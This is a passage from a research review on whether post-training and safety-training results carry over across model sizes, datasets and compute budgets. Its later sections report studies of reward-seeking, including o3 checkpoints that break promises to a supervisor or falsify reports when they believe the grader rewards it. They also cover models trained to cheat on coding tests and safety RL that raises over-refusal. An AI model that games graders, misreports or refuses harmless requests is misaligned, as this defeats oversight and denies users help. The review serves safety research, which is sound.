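With only nine combinations, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Mahadik and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so another set of runs might give a somewhat different pattern. Still, settings chosen on a smaller model could perform poorly on a larger one. The settings with the best average across all eleven benchmarks at 1.7 billion parameters had the worst average of the nine at 4 billion.

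Settings also failed to transfer between datasets. The researchers repeated the nine combinations with UltraFeedback, another public set of preference pairs, and checked how well the best settings for Ai2's data worked there. In the table's second column, 0 means those settings were the best of the nine and 1 means they were the worst. The last column shows how closely the ranking after about 30 percent of a run on Ai2's data matched the final ranking.

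| Model size | Loss from reusing settings on the other dataset | Agreement between early and final rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 14 billion | 1.00 | 0.63 |

For the two largest models, the best settings for one dataset were the worst for the other. An outsider who follows a published safety training recipe often has to substitute a different dataset, and copying the paper's learning rate and β could then give worse results than using a default.

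The last column is more encouraging because it shows that a group can start several runs on the model it wants to train, stop most of them early, and finish only the most promising. Running nine combinations for 30 percent of their length takes as much computing as 2.7 full runs, and finishing the best two adds 1.4, for a total of 4.1 instead of nine. In this study, the early scores came from runs whose learning rate was scheduled to decline over the full length, so a group copying the approach should keep the full schedule. Early rankings were also least reliable for the largest model, where stopping early would save the most computing.

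A team has to choose the right score for this search. The easiest score to compute is the DPO loss on pairs held out from training, but it was a poor guide to benchmark results. On average, the settings with the lowest loss scored about halfway between the best and the worst on the benchmarks, and for the smallest model they gave the worst chat quality of all. The best settings also depended on the type of benchmark. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for the fixed tests was five times the best one for chat.

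The study did not measure harmful answers or over-refusal. A safety team has to track both, and the best settings for one may differ from the best settings for the other, as they did for chat quality and the fixed tests. Very small models may be especially poor substitutes for larger ones. At 0.6 billion parameters, the chat rankings from two different judge models had a correlation of −0.27, compared with at least 0.90 at every larger size.

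### Does the best method change too?

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods in about 240 runs on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All the methods used the same software and base models. The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the models were trained on GSM8K's separate training problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model answered correctly in the required format.

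| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO, a DPO variant with a squared loss | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
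| SGRPO, a form of GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

Of the five methods that learn from fixed data, SimPO was the worst at every size up to 3 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion. SFT went from best at 1.5 billion to worst at 7 billion. Anyone who had chosen a method based on the smaller models' results would have chosen the wrong one for the largest model.

Size may not have caused all of this, because GSM8K's strict scoring rejects correct answers in the wrong format. That is why the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored only 10.7 percent, compared with 62.9 percent under a looser rule that accepts other formats. At 7 billion parameters, the looser rule would raise SFT's score by 3.9 points to about 80.3 percent and lower SimPO's by 4.9 points to about 80.9 percent, so almost all of the gap between them under strict scoring comes from formatting. SimPO's poor result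 at 1.5 billion parameters is harder to attribute to formatting, because the two rules' scores differed by less than 1.4 points at that size.

Li also used the same settings at every size, including a learning rate of 0.000001. Since the best learning rate for DPO changes with model size, some of the methods may have lost at one size only because the shared value suited them badly. SimPO's settings look particularly demanding. It drops DPO's reference model and compares $a_w$, the average log-probability per token of the better answer, with $a_l$, the average for the worse one:

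$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)$$

The margin γ sets how much better the preferred answer has to be. With Li's values of 0.1 for β and 0.5 for γ, the expression inside σ reaches zero only when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the other's. A typical token in the preferred answer would then have to be about 150 times as probable as one in the other answer. Both answers came from models attempting the same problems, so their averages were probably much closer than that at the start. Training toward such a distant target might harm a small model more than a large one, but testing this would require trying other values.

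The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, while the main runs on smaller models trained all the weights. Li checked whether this explained the reversal by training with and without LoRA at 3 billion parameters. SFT scored 18.0 percent with LoRA and 18.4 percent without it, and SimPO scored 6.9 percent both ways. This makes LoRA a less likely explanation. However, formatting failures dominated all the scores at that size, and Li did not train all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model.

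Few of the results have reliable repeats. A bug made the software present the training data in the same order whatever random seed Li chose, so the first set of repeated runs weren't independent. After fixing it, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each, and the ranking held. At 3 billion, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.5 and 12.4 percent, a difference as large as many of the gaps between methods. SGRPO, the best method at 1.5 billion, wasn't tested on the larger models.

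In a separate experiment at 1.5 billion parameters, Li compared plain DPO with 19 variants, using five seeds for each. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO did significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of only about one percentage point, but the experiment can't establish that. ORPO beat plain DPO by 4.1 points and still missed the threshold for significance. Since the experiment couldn't confirm a gain that large, it can't rule out a one-point gain either. Still, the results give an outsider no strong reason to pick one of these variants over plain DPO.

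The methods differed much less outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods varied by 19.3 points on GSM8K, the training task, but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder benchmark. Their average scores on three tests of general reasoning varied by 0.47 points. If safety training behaves the same way, two methods may score very differently on one jailbreak benchmark and nearly the same on another.

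### Forecasting a long RL run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a way to predict the end of an RL run from its beginning. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. They measured how often the model solved 1,000 problems that they had set aside from the training data, and fitted this curve to the results:

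$$R_C=R_0+(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and $R_C$ is the rate after $C$ GPU-hours. $A$ is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited training. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the amount of training that produces half the total gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so the success rate rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off.

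Suppose two recipes both start at a success rate of 0.25 and have a $B$ of 2. The first has a $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ of 1,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.52. The second learns more slowly, with a $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ of 2,000 GPU-hours, but has a higher ceiling of 0.61.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe, ceiling 0.52 | Slow recipe, ceiling 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
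| 16,000 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A group that stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast recipe, while one that kept going would choose the slow one. Khatri and colleagues found real cases like this. For instance, smaller batches of prompts looked better early on, but larger batches eventually overtook them.

The researchers combined the best choices from their experiments into a recipe they call ScaleRL. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and forecast its progress up to 100,000. The results followed the forecast closely. A larger mixture-of-experts model also followed its forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. The researchers used three separate runs of the recipe to estimate a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

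This is good evidence that people can predict large RL runs, but only in a limited sense. Each forecast extended a run by a factor of two or three, using the same model and training data. The larger model needed its own curve, so these results don't show that a group can predict how a 500-billion-parameter model will behave by training one with 8 billion. The fits also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about eight days on eight chips, and many small safety runs would end before that point. The forecasts worked for stable recipes, but some of the alternatives became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

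One of the largest improvements came from a software detail, the numerical precision of the final layer, which produces the token probabilities. To reduce the training-inference mismatch, the researchers had both the generating and training programs calculate this layer with 32-bit numbers. This raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their basic setup.

Removing the 32-bit calculation from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, apparently because other parts of the recipe also made training more stable. But the larger mixture-of-experts model did better with the calculation. An outsider who tested the full recipe on the smaller model could reasonably have dropped it as unnecessary, then lost performance on the larger one.

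The results from Khatri and colleagues also contradict Li's on which RL method is best. Khatri and colleagues tested three loss functions and found that GSPO and CISPO reached much higher ceilings than DAPO, a version of GRPO, so they chose CISPO for ScaleRL. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, GSPO scored 39.6 percent, far below SGRPO's 58.0, and CISPO scored 5.2, worse than no training.

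Model size could explain part of this, but the CISPO run looks broken. Li reports that clipping affected 73 to 85 percent of the updates and that the KL calculation returned invalid numbers. ScaleRL's version of CISPO also differs from Li's. It uses a capped probability ratio only as a weight on each token's update, while Li's clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Because both versions have the same name, a reader could mistake this difference for an effect of scale.

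### Safety fixes tested on larger models

The most direct evidence on safety comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents searched the literature, wrote a training program, ran it on an open-weight model, and used the score to plan their next attempt. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours.

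The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes. For example, a method that raises a model's rate of good behavior from 40 to 70 percent closes half of the gap. The agents tried to improve the geometric mean of this score over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model, and excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's performance on tests of knowledge, math or following instructions.

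Chen and colleagues then took a leading method for each failure and applied it to a larger model.

| Failure | Gap closed on the small model (%) | Small model | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96 | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Deception | 82 | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | 79 | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 67 | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
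| Social bias | 60 | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | 57 | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | 41 | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | 40 | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39 | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 26 | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |

In all ten cases, the method improved the larger model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The larger models also did at least as well as their untrained versions in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to draw out bad behavior over several turns. In four cases, including the one with the largest difference in size, the larger model also came from a different family.

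The percentages in the table probably overstate the methods' success, since each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores (44 for reward hacking). The tests on larger models avoid this problem because nobody used them to choose the method. They are fairly strong evidence that a safety fix chosen on a small model can help a model two to five times its size.

One reason may be that the agents passed on a program rather than a finished dataset. Across all the agents' attempts, 74 percent of the methods trained the model on its own answers. Running such a program on a larger model produces new examples in that model's style, which avoids some of the problems of training on another model's answers. A group that copied only the small model's examples might get a worse result.

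But the experiment can't show that the same method is still the best one, because the researchers tested only one selected method for each failure on the larger model. A method that came tenth on the small model might have done better on the larger one, as SimPO did in Li's comparison. They also compared each trained model with an untrained one, which shows whether the fix helped but not whether its learning rate was still a good choice. The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about whether methods and settings would carry over to a developer's largest models.

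The paper includes three experiments on bigger models, but in each the agents searched for a new method directly on the bigger model. Two of these experiments used models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, 12 agents worked for a week with eight H100 chips per agent, or about 16,000 GPU-hours per model, and tried to correct ten failures at once. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one.

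In the third, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. The best dataset closed 65 percent of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This suggests that a search can work on a very large model, given access to it and enough computing power. It does not show what would have happened if the researchers had reused a method from a small model.

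Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks. Developers often train models that way, so a fix that works in a short experiment could fade in a full training pipeline.

### How much settings matter in safety RL

The number of training steps can matter a great deal in safety RL, even when the reward hardly changes. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the reward, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), and how much the model relied on its chat template, the fixed text around each user message, to recognize when it should refuse. During the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly, but over-refusal and reliance on the template also increased. Between steps 40 and 100, the reward stayed near its maximum while over-refusal kept rising. After that, the updates became very small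 because almost every answer already earned the maximum reward.

A team that watched only the reward would see little difference between stopping at step 40 and stopping at step 100, although the model from step 100 would refuse more harmless requests. Shen and colleagues stopped their label-free safety training early for a similar reason. But Olmo 3's safety score rose when Ai2 greatly extended its RL run on general tasks. The right number of steps evidently depends on the prompts and the grader, so an outsider who changes either should save several checkpoints and test each one for over-refusal.

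This also limits how much a forecast like ScaleRL's could help a safety team, because the curve predicts only the quantity it is fitted to. A perfect forecast of the safety reward in this run would have predicted the plateau but not the over-refusal. In math, developers want a higher success rate on new problems, but a higher score from a safety grader may just mean that the model refuses more.

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and by training the model to give the same answer when it can't see the template. This cut over-refusal by more than 58 percent on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. But the method added at least six settings, including the weight of the new training term, a limit on its size relative to the main term, and the safety score an answer needs before the new term applies. Each setting may need to change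 with a new model or grader.

### Which of these claims holds for safety?

The strongest safety evidence suggests that small experiments can predict larger ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, all ten fixes still helped at the larger size. But the study covered a fairly small range of sizes, and its results support predicting only whether a fix will help, not how much. No study described here forecasts a safety result the way ScaleRL forecasts math scores.

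There is only a little evidence that the best safety method changes with model size. The critique step in constitutional AI noticeably helped only small models. An outside attempt to run constitutional AI on an 8-billion-parameter model ended in model collapse, but it differed from Anthropic's version in more than size.

The choice of method can matter even at a single model size. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents tried to reduce sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter model under different restrictions. When they could use only SFT, their best method closed 4.5 percent of the gap, or 6.0 percent if they also had to use public datasets without changes. When they could add a term that pulls the model toward a frozen copy of itself, much as OPSA does, the figure rose to 18.7 percent. With no restriction on the method, it reached 26.4 percent. Each figure comes from one search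 on one model, and nobody has repeated the comparison at a larger size.

The evidence that the best settings change with model size comes from chat and general benchmarks. None of the safety studies described so far varies the learning rate or the KL penalty across several model sizes. The UK AI Security Institute tried different KL penalties when it rebuilt a published safety experiment, but testing one setting doesn't show how its best value changes with scale. A safety team should still expect to retune, because DPO and GRPO use the same formulas for safety as for other tasks, and changing only the dataset was enough to make the best settings the worst.

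The ReSI framework (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows this approach by searching for a new safety recipe every time the model changes. It first attacks the current model to find its weaknesses. It then runs small trials that combine different sources of attacks with different training methods, and picks the best few combinations for full training. The trials use the same model as the full run, with less data and a smaller training budget, so they avoid the problem of transferring results between model sizes. Because a recipe that looks weak in a small trial may improve with scale, ReSI repeats a trial with more examples before rejecting the recipe if the gain was modest but much more attack data is available.

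Training each of four models with a recipe found by searching on that model cut the average success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that the training didn't include, from 86.0 to 31.5 percent. Zheng and colleagues argue that the best recipe depends on both the model and the attacks. The result supports searching on the target model, but it doesn't show how much the separate searches gained. Measuring that would require also training each model with a recipe chosen for another.

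## What does a developer's compute budget buy that a small safety run lacks?

ReSI searches for a new safety recipe every time the model changes, which is practical only if each run uses little compute. Many published safety runs are that small. Shen and colleagues trained their models for 30 steps on eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The SFT run in STAR-1 used only 6 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). The RL that turns a language model into a strong reasoner or agent uses thousands of times more compute.

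### What the large runs cost

The best public accounts of a developer's compute use come from Ai2. *Olmo 3* reports that Ai2 used 8 machines for training and 20 for generation when it trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with RL. Each machine had eight H100 GPUs, for a total of 224. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the computing behind the whole Olmo 3 family, including the experiments that led to the final models.

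| Work | GPU-hours | Type of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training, 7B chat model | 4,169 | H100 |
| Post-training, 7B reasoning model | 10,046 | H100 |
| Post-training, 32B chat model | 7,128 | H100 |
| Post-training, 32B reasoning model | 96,561 | H100 |
| All final training runs, including pretraining | 1.49 million | H100 |
| Tuning, failed runs and other experiments | 6.85 million | H100 |
| Generating training data | 4.87 million | MI250X |

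The post-training figures leave out an SFT stage that the chat and reasoning models share. The grand total of about 13.2 million GPU-hours combines hours on two kinds of chip. Morrison and colleagues count each MI250X as two GPUs, and warn that an hour on one of those GPUs is not equivalent to an hour on an H100.

Dividing the total of 96,561 GPU-hours by the 750 steps of Ai2's first RL run on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model gives about 129 GPU-hours per step. If the total also covers the extension to 2,300 steps, the figure is about 42. Both estimates are slightly high because the total includes DPO. At these rates, a group with eight H100s would need between 5 and 16 hours per step and one to three weeks for 30 steps.

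Post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the chat model of the same size, mainly because the reasoning model's answers were long, averaging over 10,000 tokens. Over the whole RL run, the trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens for the reasoning model and 564 million for the chat model. Generating answers took 87 percent of the energy in the reasoning model's post-training, while the training GPUs sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for more answers. Small safety runs therefore need little compute partly because a chat model can refuse in a sentence or two. The same number of steps would take much more compute on a model that reasons for thousands of tokens first.

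Companies run RL on a far larger scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model from the company Reflection, with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token. Its RL campaign used up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generation, and produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. If every GPU had worked the whole time, the campaign would have used about 7 million GPU-hours. Ai2 used 8.3 million GPU-hours for all its training runs and experiments on Olmo 3, and Reflection's GB300 chips are considerably faster than the H100s Ai2 used. Reflection also found that the model's capabilities kept improving with more RL and showed no sign of a plateau, so developers have a reason to keep spending.

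*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an outside attempt to reproduce an OpenAI result about training models to be truthful and open to correction. The safety run used 100 steps of GRPO with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 51,200 rollouts. Reflection generated about 2,000 times as many rollouts.

### The experiments before the final run

Most of the compute a developer uses goes to finding a recipe that works, before the final run. Experiments accounted for 82 percent of the H100 time on Olmo 3. The share was higher in post-training, at 91 to 93 percent for RL and 97.1 percent for DPO. DPO's share was the highest because its final runs were small and Ai2 tried many alternatives.

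Ai2 may not be unusual in this. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs make up only 10 to 23 percent of research computing at three major AI companies.

A good published recipe can spare an outsider many of those experiments. Post-training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model costs about $20,000 at $2 per H100-hour, the price Ai2 uses in its estimates. A university group could plausibly afford to repeat that run with Ai2's public code and data, although it could not have afforded the search that produced the recipe. If the group changed the data or the model, it would have to repeat some of that search, since the best settings may change too.

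These figures suggest that safety training can take little compute even when the capability RL around it (RL on skills such as mathematics, programming and tool use) takes a lot. An outsider who copies only the safety stage can find out what it does to a finished model. In a developer's pipeline, however, the model may go through much capability RL before, during or after the safety stage.

### Does safety survive later training?

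RL changes a model's behavior on prompts that weren't in its training, because all its behavior depends on the same weights. A run on math problems contains no harmful requests, so the reward doesn't directly maintain the model's refusals. They may survive, weaken or improve as a side effect.

Experiments have found different effects of further training on safety. In an October 2025 experiment, training models with RL to use search weakened their refusals across 16 configurations. In one from March 2026, safety gains persisted through further training for helpfulness. Olmo 3's safety score rose during its long RL run on general tasks.

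The first two experiments differ in what the later training taught. Search training rewards a model for looking things up and returning an answer. If the model learns to search as soon as it receives a question, that habit competes with refusing, which also has to happen near the start of a response. Helpfulness training changes how a model responds to requests it should fulfill, and it can do that without making the model act before considering whether to refuse. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments can't confirm it because they also differ in models and training methods. A direct test would give the same safety-trained model both kinds of later training for the same number of steps.

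Outsiders can run tests like that on small models. A group could post-train two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with Ai2's recipe, adding a safety stage before RL in only one of them, and compare how safe they are at the end. At Ai2's price, the two runs would cost about $40,000 together, plus the safety stage. The comparison would show whether the effect of the safety stage lasts through thousands of GPU-hours of RL on math, code and chat, but not whether it lasts through millions of GPU-hours, or when the model spends most of its training acting as an agent.

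Most outsiders work in the opposite order, adding safety training after capability RL, because they start with an open-weight model whose developer has finished training it. This gives them the results of the developer's capability RL without having to run it themselves. Samyani and Jozdien, for example, got their clearest results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But a group that works in this order can't learn whether the effects of its safety training would have lasted if the capability RL had come afterward.

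### How RL can spread a trait that nobody rewards

A large RL run may also change why a model behaves well. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers study traits that become more common during RL although the reward doesn't depend on them. They use the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In a simple case, where an update changes how likely each answer is but not the answers themselves, it reduces to

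$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$$

Here $z$ is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and $\bar z$ is the share of answers with the trait. The update multiplies an answer's probability by $w$. The equation means that a trait spreads if training tends to make the answers that have it more likely.

Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, and an update makes the two correct ones 1.2 times as likely and the two wrong ones 0.8 times as likely. If both correct answers happen to mention the grader and the wrong ones don't, the share of answers that mention it rises from 50 to 60 percent, even if mentioning it doesn't affect the grade. If one correct answer and one wrong answer mention it, the share stays at 50 percent.

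The researchers first tested this with GRPO on a toy model that had a fixed list of possible actions. They kept the reward the same and varied how closely the trait was correlated with an action's quality and how common the trait was among the actions. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked the changes closely. If no action had the trait at the start, it could not spread.

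That last condition is one reason the size of a run could matter. If a model shows some trait once in a million rollouts, a run the size of Reflection's would contain about 100 examples for training to reinforce. A run of 51,200 rollouts would have about a 5 percent chance of containing even one. The real rate would change as the model learned, but a small run can easily miss a rare strategy that a large run reinforces.

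### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

One trait that might spread this way is reward-seeking, the tendency to do what the grader seems to want instead of what the user or developer wants. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they checked the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

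It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 10,000 rollouts. If it splits them across 10 tasks, each task gets 1,000, which may be enough for the model to learn tricks that work only on that task. If it splits them across 1,000 tasks, each gets only 10, which leaves little time for those tricks to develop. But a habit that raises the score on every task, such as working out what the grader checks for, can gain from all 10,000 rollouts in both cases.

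An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a mathematical toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating is roughly a straight line when both initial rarity and training variety are on logarithmic scales, so each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety needed for it to dominate grows by about the same factor.

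Varied training should also favor reading instructions carefully and checking one's work, since these habits, like reward-seeking, raise scores on most tasks. The prediction that it favors reward-seeking is worrying mainly because developers usually vary the training to correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson. If a model has learned to run to the right because the coin it should collect is always there, a developer can move the coin. But a model that has learned to please the grader will still score well after any such change, as long as it guesses correctly what the grader wants.

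### The experiment on o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reward-seeking grew during an RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 on capabilities, without safety training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied several checkpoints from the run.

Ordinary tests can't easily detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and one that tries to help the user act the same way whenever the grader rewards helping the user. Telling the model in its prompt that the grader rewards something else doesn't work well either, because some models recognized this as a test and chose the user's preference, expecting graders to reward that.

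The researchers instead changed what the models had learned about graders. They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that presented invented facts as true. One copy's documents described graders that reward a certain coding style, $f$, and developers who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

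$$\text{grader gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

The gap is how often a model uses style $f$ after reading that the grader ($G$) prefers it and the developer ($D$) doesn't, minus how often it uses $f$ after reading the reverse. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of 0, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 1. A negative gap means the model follows the developer's preference more often than the grader's.

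Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favor of the grader tended to grow between the early and late checkpoints. Gaps between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents or following anyone's stated preferences.

A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, in percent.

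| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in RL | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty did make it keep its promise. This is the more troubling result for anyone who relies on safety tests, because the good behavior depended on what the model had learned about the grader. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, the documents again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

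The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, that version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Redwood thought a version of another open model, Kimi K2.5, had learned to cheat less thoroughly, and that version changed much less.

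All the checkpoints in the o3 experiment came from one run, so the experiment shows that reward-seeking grew as RL went on. It doesn't test the prediction about variety, because it can't show whether a narrower set of tasks would have prevented that growth. The models also had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

Højmark and colleagues argue that safety training on a reward-seeking model may only teach it what graders reward in certain situations. They cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A safety recipe could therefore pass every test on a small model that has had little RL, then teach a heavily trained model to behave well only when it expects a grader to check.

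### What a small budget can answer

A small group can directly investigate most questions about what a safety stage does. It can compare datasets and graders, measure over-refusal, and check whether a few hundred steps of later training undo the stage's effects. These experiments fit on a few GPUs if the model is small and its answers are short. A group with tens of thousands of dollars can repeat the full post-training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with and without a safety stage.

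Small groups can also study reward-seeking by causing it on purpose. In a fellowship project described in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b in varied coding environments that a model could cheat. Both models learned to cheat, also cheated in environments with a different structure, and sought reward more often than before. A safety team could test on models like these whether its recipe removes reward-seeking or only hides it. But because the researchers chose environments that rewarded cheating, their results can't show how often reward-seeking develops in a run that a developer has tried to make cheat-proof.

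Answering that question takes a long RL run on varied tasks, as does studying rare strategies or whether safety lasts through a developer's full training. Testing van der Weij and colleagues' prediction at that scale would take at least two such runs, with the same compute but different amounts of task variety. Outsiders can't pay for these runs, but they may not need to if they can get a developer's checkpoints. The measurement in the o3 experiment requires only fine-tuning and some coding tests. The checkpoints were the scarce part, and OpenAI shared them with Apollo. Ai2 has published checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3, so an outside group could make the same measurement on those now, although Ai2's RL was much smaller than that of the leading companies and covered fewer kinds of task.

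## What happened when outsiders rebuilt published safety results?

Many safety training stages cost little to run, so outside groups have been able to test what developers reported. In a rebuild, outsiders repeat a published recipe or experiment with other models and tools. They usually have to replace the developer's model, data and training system together, so a different result could come from any of these changes. A group would have to run the same procedure on models of different sizes to attribute the difference to scale, and change only the training system to attribute it to infrastructure.

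### Constitutional AI on Llama 3 8B

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) rebuilt constitutional AI on a model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's. Zhang took the principles and harmful prompts from Anthropic's public releases and kept both training stages (self-revision and AI comparisons).

Zhang changed most of the rest of the method. Instead of Anthropic's helpful-only model, Zhang started with Llama and fine-tuned it on Alpaca-GPT4, a public set of instructions and answers. In the second stage, GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair, and Zhang used DPO instead of a reward model and RL. Zhang trained on about 10,000 revised answers and 5,000 comparisons, while Anthropic used about 731,000 and 183,000.

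The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell from 71 to 42 percent. The model's average score on MT-Bench, a two-turn chat test, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of this loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, while the first-turn score fell from 6.84 to 6.63. The final model also sometimes ended its answers by repeating polite closing lines over and over.

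Zhang calls this model collapse and concludes that small models may struggle to improve themselves. But Zhang also traced the repetition to the revised answers in the data, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The model learned to repeat whole sentences in the same way. Zhang argues that a larger model would have been less affected, but did not test this explanation by running a larger model or by retraining the small one on cleaned data.

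Zhang fine-tuned the model on single questions with one revised answer each, so a lack of practice with follow-up questions might also explain the poor second turn. DPO could have contributed too, because its loss can fall even while both answers in a pair become less likely. The paper reports no scores for the model between the two stages, so readers can't tell which stage made it worse.

The explanation based on size has spread anyway. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites the Llama experiment as evidence that synthetic data can make smaller models collapse.

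Zhang recommends having a more capable model check the revisions. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a pipeline that goes further by having Hermes 3, an open model with 405 billion parameters, criticize and revise first answers written by a 7-billion-parameter model. The public scripts cover every stage from data generation to evaluation. A group using this approach still needs hardware that can run a very large model, or a service that runs it, but only has to train the small one.

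### Deliberative alignment with public rules

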